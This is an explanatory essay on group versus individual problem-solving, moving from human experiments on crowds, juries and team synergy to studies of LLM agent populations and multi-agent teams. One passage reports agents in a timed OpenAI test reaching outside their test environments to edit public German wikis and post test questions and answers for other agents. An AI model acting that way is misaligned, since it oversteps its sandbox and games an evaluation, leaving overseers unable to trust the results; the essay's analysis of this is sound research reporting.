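Researchers can't separate reasoning from cooperation in the historical record, but in a laboratory they can give the same problem to people working alone and to people working together. The size of the group's advantage depends on whether the group is compared with its average member or with the same number of people working separately. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of solving a puzzle alone, and a group of three solves it half the time. The group does much better than its average member, but at least one of three people working separately would solve the puzzle 66 percent of the time, so talking may have lowered the group's chance of success overall.

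Psychologists often compare a real group with a "nominal group", a set of people who work separately. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, use "weak synergy" for a group that beats the average member of a nominal group and "strong synergy" for one that beats the best member. They note that earlier experiments often found weak synergy but rarely strong synergy. Researchers who test teams of AI agents also have to choose whether to compare a team with the average or the best of the agents working separately.

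### Pooling votes

A group's majority vote can be more accurate than its individual members even if they don't work together. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered voters who choose between two options, one of which is correct. If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three are right 21.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

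This result, the Condorcet jury theorem, requires the voters' errors to be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee this, because voters may still share evidence and habits of thought. For example, a witness who lies convincingly can mislead the whole jury.

For example, suppose three quarters of cases are straightforward, and each voter gets 70 percent of those right. The remaining cases are misleading, and each voter gets only 30 percent right. A single voter is still right 60 percent of the time overall. A majority of three is now right 64.2 percent of the time, and even an enormous crowd can't do better than 75 percent, because it gets nearly every misleading case wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a revised theorem along these lines, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than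 small groups.

Even that conclusion depends on how common the misleading cases are. In the models of *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014), accuracy keeps rising with group size in only a minority of environments. If voters get 90 percent of easy cases and 40 percent of misleading ones right, and the two kinds are equally common, one person is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of three 66.2 percent, a majority of five 65.4 percent and a huge crowd only 50 percent. The crowd does worse than the group of three because most of its members will almost certainly fall for a misleading clue, while two members of the smaller group may happen to overlook it.

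### Pooling estimates

The most famous example of pooled estimates comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors competed to guess the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and published his analysis in 1907. Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and kept 787 (Wallis, 2014, *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*). The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of 0.75 percent (*Collective intelligence through aggregation*, 2026). The mean guess had no error.

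The usual explanation is that some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors cancel. An identity makes this exact. If the guesses have a mean of *c* and the true value is *θ*, then

(*c* − *θ*)² = average of (guess − *θ*)² − average of (guess − *c*)².

The social scientist Scott Page summarizes this as crowd error equals average error minus diversity. Suppose three people guess that Galton's ox weighs 1,100, 1,180 and 1,290 pounds. Their average squared error is about 6,131 and their diversity is about 6,067. The difference of 64 is the crowd's squared error, since their mean guess of 1,190 is 8 pounds too low.

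The identity holds for any set of numbers, so it cannot show that crowds are accurate. If all three people had guessed 100 pounds more, their guesses would have been just as diverse, but their mean would have been 92 pounds too high. Recruiting someone who guesses wildly adds diversity but also raises the average error.

A crowd can also beat most of its members without being accurate. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that if the true value is above the median guess, the median must be closer to it than every guess in the lower half.

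Page gives another formula that shows how quickly the benefit of numbers runs out. For *n* people, the expected squared error of the mean is

*B*² + *V*/*n* + *C* × (*n* − 1)/*n*,

where *B* is the bias that everyone shares, *V* is the variance of individual guesses and *C* is their covariance, meaning how far people tend to err in the same direction on the same occasion. Only *V*/*n* shrinks as people join. With an invented bias of 20 pounds, a variance of 4,900 and a covariance of 900, one person is typically off by about 73 pounds, ten people by 41 and a thousand people by 36. The first nine extra people help far more than the next 990.

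The visitors at Plymouth were competing for a prize, not cooperating, and Galton pooled their judgments afterward. Pooling therefore needs someone to collect and combine the judgments, but it does not need shared intentionality.

Discussion can improve a group's estimates in a way that averaging does not. Stafford describes an experiment in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* in which some groups learned to break a hard estimate into smaller ones and work through the calculation together. Their errors were about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller than those of groups that had only shared their initial estimates. Averaging the answers of people who used the method on their own did not bring the same benefit.

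### Problems with answers that people can check

Groups do especially well when one member can prove an answer to the others. The standard example is the Wason selection task. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose the A and the 4. The correct answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

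In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 percent of students working alone chose correctly, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. Only about 40 percent of the groups would be expected to include someone who could have solved the task alone, so discussion must have led some groups to an answer that none of their members would have found alone. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, from 9 to 50 percent in one by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, and from 20 to 63 percent in one by Hugo Mercier and colleagues.

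People can also get this benefit without discussion. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* reports that people learned the Wason task just as well in competitive auctions, where their interests conflicted, as in ordinary groups. Seeing the payoffs from their choices and having access to other people's information helped them learn. As in Henrich's model of skill, people learned from one another without sharing a goal.

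Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) found strong synergy on a harder puzzle. Each of ten letters stood for a different digit, and participants had to work out which. On each turn, they proposed a sum in letters, such as A + D, and learned the answer, also in letters. They could then test a guess about what a letter stood for. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, according to The Psychologist. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) likewise found that groups of three beat pairs, single people and the best members of nominal groups, whose members worked alone, on arithmetic puzzles written in letters.

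Laughlin attributed the result to people's ability to generate and adopt correct answers, reject wrong ones and process information together, according to ScienceBlog's *groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*. Rejecting wrong answers may be easier than finding correct ones. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four and sets of four separate individuals tried to work out a hidden rule. The groups avoided implausible rules as well as the best of the four individuals but found correct rules only about as well as the second-best.

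Strong synergy, in which a group outperforms its best member, varies widely between groups. In an experiment from *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, 79 groups scored an average of 9.80 points above their average member but only 0.01 above their best member. The difference between a group's score and its best member's had a standard deviation of 9.63 points, so some groups did much better than their best member and others did much worse.

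### Process loss and harder tasks

The psychologist Ivan Steiner described a group's performance as its potential minus its process losses, meaning whatever its members lose by having to work together. Members may wait for one another, defer to a confident person who is wrong, or free-ride by making less effort because they expect others to do the work.

Almaatouq and colleagues measured some of these losses. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences as far as possible without breaking rules about who could live near whom. The easier problems included one with six students, four rooms and two rules, and the hardest had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. After testing 1,200 people individually, the researchers randomly assigned those who returned to work alone or in groups of three that communicated by text. The usable data came from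 234 individuals and 196 groups.

The groups found better solutions than the average member of a nominal group, but slightly worse ones than the member who had scored highest in the earlier test. They were also less efficient (score divided by time) than the best individuals on simple problems, but on the hardest problems they beat even the most efficient individuals.

Almaatouq and colleagues used the time stamp on each move to measure how groups spent their time. Groups kept exploring for longer after finding their best solution, and then took longer to agree to submit. These delays were about the same at every level of difficulty, but groups saved more time reaching their best solution as the problems got harder, until the time saved exceeded the delays. Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the highest-scoring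 individuals.

This is a large and careful experiment, but its measure of efficiency counts elapsed time rather than total hours worked. On the hardest problems, a group of three took about as long as the fastest individual, so it used about three times as many working hours. An employer might still want a group for one urgent problem, but might do better to assign three equally hard problems to one person each.

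*Better together* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of problem over video calls and found nearly the opposite pattern. On easy problems, people in groups scored 100 percent of the maximum and individuals 94 percent. On harder ones, groups scored 90 percent and individuals 94 percent, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

This is weak evidence against the earlier result. The 42 people who worked together formed only 14 groups, seven at each level of difficulty, and the analysis treated them as 42 separate people although each group shared one score. Even the harder problems had only eight students, six rooms and eight rules. One member also shared a screen for the group, whereas Almaatouq's participants could all move different students at the same time. Still, the contrast suggests that a group's advantage depends on whether its members can work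 in parallel.

Working together can also make pairs perform worse on hard tasks, as *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) concluded from a study of volunteers who classified wildlife images. A task's difficulty alone therefore does not predict whether a group will have an advantage over individuals.

### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups have one too. They gave 192 small groups a variety of tasks and found that a single factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in performance.

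A group's score on this factor correlated at 0.52 with how well it played checkers against a computer and at 0.28 with its performance on an architectural design task, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. The score correlated at only 0.15 with members' average intelligence, which accounted for about 2 percent of the variation. Groups scored higher if members took turns speaking and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, apparently because women did better on the eye test.

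If this is right, working well together is largely separate from individual intelligence, as supporters of the cooperative account might hope. But in three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. They found no advantage for groups that took turns evenly or had more women. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed earlier data the same year and argued that a general factor explained too little of groups' performance on many of the tasks. They also suggested that a few groups that made little effort on any task could make it look as if there were a general factor.

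In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others answered with an analysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. But *g versus c*, a review from the same year, shows that all the attempts by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor succeeded, while all the independent attempts partly or completely failed. Only seven of the review's 19 samples were independent.

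That pattern is a good reason for doubt, although it does not show that anyone did anything wrong. Woolley's circle may have chosen better tasks, or analyzed the data in ways that favored the factor. One of its replications, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, found that the eye test predicted collective intelligence just as well in groups that communicated only by text, whose members could not see each other. The test may therefore measure a broader understanding of other people, or partly measure general intelligence, as Bates and Gupta suspected.

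*High-performing teams*, a later study, found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, scores on the eye test or the share of women. Conscientious members did seem to help. It also cites analyses of many earlier studies in which group performance had a correlation of 0.31 with members' average intelligence and 0.14 with their conscientiousness. These correlations are low enough that teamwork could still matter a lot, but the evidence is not strong that groups have a general ability largely independent of their members' intelligence.

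### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months.

The World team deliberated before voting. Each side had about a day per move. Four young players recommended moves, and participants debated them on a bulletin board and analyzed positions with computers. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, combined everyone's suggestions and refutations in a single, constantly updated analysis. Much stronger players began sending her their ideas, and voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Her 10th move had never been played before and made the game far more difficult for Kasparov, who later wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. Three years earlier,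 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd.

The game also contains a clear process loss. At move 54, Krush recommended advancing a pawn, while another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a queen move that would have drawn. The voters followed Krush, which gave Kasparov a forced win. Deferring to her had kept the World's play consistent for months, but it also meant that the voters adopted her mistakes. In Page's terms, their errors had a high covariance, so 50,000 votes contained far fewer than 50,000 independent judgments.

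Kasparov's victory shows that a very capable individual can beat a large and fairly well-organized group of mostly weaker people. But it was only one game, and chess suits individuals unusually well because both sides can see the whole board, a player needs nobody else's labor to make a move, and one brilliant idea is worth more than thousands of ordinary ones. The World came close to a draw, which is equally informative about what organization can do for a group, although grandmasters and computers helped, so the result was not due to the number of voters alone.

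### From small groups to firms, sciences and states

In most of these experiments, a group did about as well as its best member, or a little better or worse. This gives individual ability a larger role than it has in popular versions of the cooperative account, since replacing an average member with a brilliant one could help a group as much as better teamwork. But the experimenters chose tasks that one person could finish alone, because they needed individual results to compare with the group's.

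Many firms do work that no individual could do. Suppose a product requires ten crafts that each take five years to learn. Ten people can start making it after five years of training, while one person would need 50 years just to learn how. The group's best member produces nothing alone, so the group's advantage is much larger than 10 or 20 percent. Laboratory groups of strangers with the same instructions and no special training cannot show this kind of advantage.

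They may also be misleading about process losses. A group of three contains three pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a group of a hundred contains 4,950. Firms reduce this need with managers, fixed roles and written procedures, but experimental groups lack most of these. Almaatouq and colleagues suspect that their groups were slow to submit partly because nobody was in charge. Larger groups could therefore lose much more or much less than these groups did, depending on how they are organized.

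Scientists can often settle an argument with a proof or an experiment, so the findings on checkable problems should apply to them fairly well. But scientists also build on results that a collective brain has accumulated over centuries, while a group that meets for an hour inherits almost nothing from earlier groups. The experiments therefore measure the gain from discussion and leave out the gain from accumulated knowledge.

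The results are harder to extend to states. The jury theorem applies only when one option is correct, and voters often disagree about what a good outcome would be. Even when there is a correct option, millions of voters may rely on the same few news sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the idea that huge electorates are even approximately infallible. Voters also cannot check a policy the way a group of students can check the back of a card, because the policy's effects may take years to appear and nobody sees what would have happened under the alternative.

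## Experiments on conventions, cooperation and culture in populations of AI agents

Researchers have recently begun to test how populations of language models behave without managers or fixed roles. In most of the experiments, each agent is just a model that reads a description of its situation, makes a choice and then reads an updated description.

If AI agents end up acting alike, they may be pursuing a goal together, as human partners do. They may instead be conforming to the majority, or reproducing behavior described in their training text. These explanations can overlap, since a model may have learned to conform from text about people who did.

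### Conventions that nobody imposed

The naming game tests whether a convention can arise without anyone imposing it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran it with groups of 24 copies of the same model. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five encounters. The instructions never mentioned a wider population, and points depended only on agreement within the pair.

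With each of the four models tested, the whole group nevertheless settled on a single letter, and with three of them it did so within about 15 rounds of play across the population. Groups of 200 also reached consensus. When the choice was only between Q and M, Llama 3.1 repeated its letter after a success 99.4 percent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 percent of the time.

Chance alone did not determine which letter won. On its first move, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. But an agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. This asymmetry tilted whole populations toward M, and a test of one agent's first move would have missed it.

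Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent could overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) extends this work to populations of different sizes. According to City St George's, Baronchelli's university, the size at which behavior changes depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding.

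Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they have read about such games. They showed the instructions to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, which is to repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. If agents had rigidly followed the textbook advice for two players, different pairs would have stayed stuck on different letters. Memorizing the outcome would also not explain why a committed minority could change it.

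Both sides are partly right. The models probably learned to repeat what works from their training text, but that text is unlikely to have taught Llama 3.1 to prefer M after one particular sequence of failures. However, the experiment gives no evidence of a shared goal, because an agent that believes it has a single opponent cannot be trying to help a population agree.

### The pull of the majority

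De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, let agents see the whole group. Each agent started with a random opinion, A or B, and neither was better. One agent at a time read a list of everyone else's current opinions and chose again. For nearly every model, the chance of choosing A was close to

*P* = ½ × [1 + tanh(β*m*)],

where *m* is A's lead as a share of the group, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. (The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.)

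Suppose 30 of 50 agents favor A and 20 favor B, so the lead *m* is 0.2. If β is 2, an agent chooses A with probability ½ × (1 + tanh 0.4), or 69 percent. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55 percent. After every agent chooses, the expected lead is tanh(β*m*), which is 0.38 when β is 2 and 0.10 when β is 0.5. With further rounds, the lead grows to about 0.96 when β is 2 and shrinks toward zero when β is 0.5. For small numbers tanh *x* is almost equal to *x*, so each round multiplies a small lead by about β, and the lead grows only if β is above 1.

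A β above 1 produces a lasting majority but not necessarily unanimity. With a β of 2, about 2 percent of agents dissent at any moment. That is one agent in a group of 50, so the group sometimes becomes unanimous when that agent switches to the majority view, but it is about 20 agents in a group of 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that unanimity requires β to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

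For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a critical group size above which its agents are very unlikely to become unanimous. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. De Marzo and colleagues compare these figures with Dunbar's number, an estimate of about 200 for humans, and conclude that some models can coordinate on a larger scale than informal human groups.

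That comparison is weak. Dunbar's number is an estimate of how many personal relationships someone can maintain, but the agents had none to maintain and could see a complete, current list of opinions. Nobody gave people the same task, and a thousand people who could see such a list might also agree on A fairly quickly.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues that the limit comes from how well a model detects the majority in a long list. All the models tested consistently detected a large majority, but some became worse at detecting a slim one as the list grew. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the vote count as well as the list, its β stopped falling and the limit disappeared. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, had no limit even without the count.

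This is good evidence that the critical size is not a fixed property of AI societies. But GPT-4o may have been able to identify the majority all along. When Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common, its performance did not decline with length, and De Marzo and colleagues had also found little difference between models in simple counting. GPT-4o may just not have counted carefully when asked about its own opinion.

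Itkin also uses a looser standard of consensus, which requires only a β above 1. DeepSeek's model meets this standard at every group size, with a β of about 1.9. But under De Marzo and colleagues' stricter rule, the model would stop reaching unanimity at about 45 agents.

The agents in these experiments were conforming. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* notes that they were neither told to cooperate nor rewarded for agreeing. In the same article, De Marzo warned that agents individually well aligned with human wishes could settle into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity."

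### Agreeing when preferences differ

Agents have more reason to hold out when they prefer different outcomes. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) connected 36 agents in a network and gave them up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent could see only its neighbors' choices. If all 36 agreed, those that preferred the winning color earned £0.20 and the rest earned £0.15. Otherwise, none earned anything.

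OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in 129 of 180 games. Six open models, all much older, did so in only 2 of 1,080 games under the same conditions. People in similar experiments succeeded between 18 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the setup. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the open models partly because it gave up its preferred color more readily when most of its neighbors disagreed.

Agents could not always reach agreement by following their neighbors. When the network consisted of nine tightly connected groups of four, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 30 games without messages, because an agent can agree with most of its neighbors while the network as a whole is split. When neighbors could exchange messages, it succeeded in 18 of 30 games. One agent passed on a report of a larger blue cluster beyond its neighbors and proposed that its red group switch to blue together.

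This comes closer to a shared goal than anything in the naming game. The agents knew that they needed everyone's agreement, and some told others about things the others could not see, as Tomasello expects of good partners. But the experimenters supplied the goal, and the agents may have been imitating human teamwork from their training text. Jones and colleagues also did not test for joint commitment, for instance by having an agent agree to switch and then break the agreement to see whether the others objected.

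### Groups of humans and agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired partners separately described the same abstract figure, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity of the final descriptions.

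| Share of agents in the group | Strength of consensus |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

When a group had only a few agents, the agents adapted to the humans and helped them agree. With more agents, neither side fully adapted to the other. When agents formed a large majority, the humans moved toward them. Groups with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit," while groups with 75 percent agents used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical."

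The agents' influence came largely from their similarity. As copies of one model, they described the figure in similar ways from the start, and they changed their descriptions less than the humans did. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with a weaker model that was less consistent from round to round, consensus in the group that was one-third agents rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

The humans seem to have conformed without being persuaded. In groups with fewer agents, they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. That reluctance disappeared in the group with 75 percent agents, yet people there agreed less with the final description. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the experiment used only one family of models and few participants of each kind in some groups. The group with the fewest agents had only three, and the group with the most had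 only six humans.

### Social dilemmas

Everyone in Jones's game gained from agreement. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three games in which agents could gain by free riding. One was a public goods game in which contributions doubled before everyone shared them. In another, the group earned a bonus only if at least half its members paid to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvested a resource that regrew if they showed restraint.

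The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies, telling them to be either selfish or public-spirited. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. The programs played for 512 simulated users, who tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by users who were earning more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the groups earned the following shares of the possible range, where 0 is the lowest total a group could earn and 100 the highest.

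| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 91 | 15 |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in the larger groups. As with people, players get back less of what they give when the group is larger. In the public goods game, a player got back half a coin for each coin given in a group of four, but only 0.03 coins in a group of 64. Small groups were also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then did well enough for others to copy them.

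These results are better evidence about the games than about what language models would do if left to themselves. The strategies were selfish because the researchers asked for selfish ones, and simulated users, not the models, copied them. The agents could not talk, recognize one another or punish anyone, so they lacked the means Fehr and Gächter's human players had used to keep contributions high. The models did differ, though. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's "selfish" strategies still earned a good share of the possible total, while groups made up of GPT's earned almost the minimum.

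Institutions might help agents just as they help people. For example, the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn virtual money according to what they contribute.

### When resources are scarce

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied a problem in which agents do badly if they act alike. Seven agents, which could stand for cars near a charging station, repeatedly decided whether to try for a resource with room for between one and six of them. An agent scored a point by trying when there was room for everyone who tried, or by holding back when there was not.

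When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, a population of simple randomizers overloaded it least, and populations that combined different models with a learning rule did worse. With more room, the order reversed, and the learning populations almost never caused an overload. In the scarcest case, demand exceeded capacity about 91 percent of the time, yet some individual agents won 84 percent of their rounds.

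The experiment does not fully support the paper's title. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, and Johnson added the learning rule as separate code. The simple agents also had an advantage, because Johnson matched how often they tried to the available capacity. When there was room for two of the seven agents, each tried two-sevenths of the time, so average demand equaled capacity and overloads occurred in only about 32 percent of rounds. Johnson briefly reports a more direct test, in which Mori and colleagues put GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same game and found that more capable models did worse.

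Regardless of these details, agents that make the same forecast will all rush for the charger and then all hold back. The tendency to match others, which solves the naming game, is a handicap here. Agents with a shared goal could take turns, but Johnson's agents had no way to arrange this.

### Culture that outlives its makers

Language models usually do not learn permanently from what happens to them, so a population of agents can build up knowledge only by storing it outside the models. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world that makes this possible. Agents move around a grid, gather energy, talk, reproduce and eventually die. They can also write texts that remain after they die, which later agents can read and change.

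*TerraLingua* lists three conditions for cumulative culture: accurate transmission between individuals or generations, retention of useful changes, and repeated improvement or recombination of what survives. In its simulations, agents developed cooperative norms, divided labor, tried to govern themselves, and wrote families of texts that descended from earlier ones.

It is hard to tell how much of this the agents invented. Language models are trained on human writing about councils, laws and shared granaries, so an agent that proposes a council may be recalling one. Another language model, which the researchers call the AI Anthropologist, interpreted the agents' behavior, and it may tend to recognize human institutions for the same reason. The lineages of texts are better evidence, because agents had to read earlier texts to build on them. But a lineage shows cumulative culture in the sense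 used for humans only if its later texts contain something that a single agent could not have produced.

### Agents in the wild

Researchers have mostly had to observe agents outside the laboratory on platforms built for agents, such as the social network Moltbook. In May and June 2026, however, thousands of agents began helping one another on a few small German wikis not intended for them. OpenAI was testing the agents on a series of timed questions, and the agents discovered that they could edit the wikis from inside their test environments. Agents that had reached later questions posted their questions and answers so that others taking the same test could prepare. Each agent ran for an hour or two and kept no memory afterward.

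De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analyzed the full record of edits, focusing on 1,201 usernames, which correspond roughly to agents. They found that newcomers copied what they could see in proportion to how often they saw it. If a page took up a fifth of the 100 most recent edits, a newcomer who wrote on an existing page had about a one-in-five chance of choosing it. If six of the last 30 usernames contained "Scout," about a fifth of new ones did too.

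Wording followed a similar rule. If a share ρ of the examples on a page used form A, the chance that a newcomer would use it was

*P* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × ρ,

where *a* is the chance of writing A after seeing only B, and *b* is the chance of writing B after seeing only A. Some agents called the fourth question "R4" and others "#4." Suppose *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.04, which are typical values for terms coined on the wiki. On a page where 60 percent of the examples say "R4," a newcomer then writes "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.6, or about 60 percent. Agents copied habits such as capitalization less faithfully, probably because the models already had their own.

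Simulations based on these rules closely matched the record. In the simulation of usernames, agents used 252 distinct name parts, compared with 256 on the wiki. The simulations did not represent quality, prestige or goals. De Marzo and colleagues point out that such a population is easy to steer, because whoever writes first on a page sets the pattern for everyone after them.

The wiki only partly met *TerraLingua*'s conditions. Pages typically survived for about 15 days, long after their authors were gone, and newcomers copied them fairly accurately. But the agents never built an index, and 88 percent of the pages had no links pointing to them. In Henrich's model of human skill, progress depends on learners picking out the best netmaker, whereas these agents copied whatever was most visible. This does not show that they could not recognize quality, because a username or a label for a question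 has no best version, and the study did not test whether they could tell good answers from bad ones.

Copying also does not explain why the agents posted their answers. An agent would soon cease to exist, so it had little to gain from helping others that were behind it. Tomasello treats informing others purely for their benefit as distinctively human. The agents may have been helping one another toward a common goal of passing the test. Or they may have been doing what people in their training text often do when they find a public page about a question they can answer. The record of what each agent wrote and could have read is not enough to tell these motives apart.

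## How teams of AI agents perform compared with single agents

The agents on the German wikis had no manager and no assigned roles. Developers who build teams of agents on purpose usually supply both. One agent divides up a job, several others do the parts, and another may check the results. For example, a single command in Google's coding tool Antigravity starts a group of named agents with a shared message board and a verifier, according to Antigravity's *Swarm (/swarm)*.

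A team usually runs more computation than one agent does, so a team that beats one agent may only have spent more. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore compares a team with the best single agent that has the same total budget. Developers usually count this budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If agents work in a chain and each passes a message to the next, the team uses about

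(*L* + 1) × *x* + 2*mL*

tokens, where *L* is the number of handoffs, *x* is what each agent spends on its own work and *m* is the length of a message. Messages count twice because one agent writes them and another reads them. Suppose five agents share a budget of 10,000 tokens and pass along four messages of 500 tokens each. The messages use up 4,000 tokens, which leaves each agent 1,200 to work with. A single agent could spend all 10,000 on the problem. Messages are thus a form of process loss, and the team has to gain enough from dividing the work to make up for them.

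### Where teams gain and where they lose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In "independent" teams, the agents never talked and a program joined their answers. In the other three kinds, agents debated as equals, reported to an orchestrator, or did both. The table gives each team's success rate relative to a single agent's, so a rise from 35 to 63 percent counts as a gain of 81 percent.

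| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, using a team instead of a single agent lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations. The Minecraft tasks had no parts worth dividing among agents. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the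 inventory.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. Below that rate, teams do not always help much. Single agents did about equally badly at financial analysis, command-line tasks and web research, but teams did much better than single agents only in financial analysis. Whether a job divides into separate parts seems to matter more than how hard it is.

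The teams in this study may have used more tokens than the single agents. Kim and colleagues say they matched total tokens, but they also report that single agents had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as teams that combined debate with an orchestrator, although both succeeded about equally often. Those results are impossible if both used the same number of tokens, so the researchers may have matched the token limits rather than the tokens used. If so, the teams had an advantage and still did no better than single agents on average.

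The paper's figure of 17.2 for how much independent teams amplify errors is an estimate of the extra computation that errors caused. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents. An orchestrator caught some mistakes, such as agents forgetting facts established earlier. But the teams with the most elaborate structure misread messages or gave agents conflicting assignments 12.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for teams that only had an orchestrator.

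Adding agents eventually stops helping. In web research, one of Google's older models did best in teams of seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, although a team of eight still used more tokens in total than a smaller one.

### Why one agent is often enough

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from teams. Let *C* be everything a single agent can see, and let *M* be the messages that agents in a team write from the same material. Then

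lowest possible error rate given *C* ≤ lowest possible error rate given *M*.

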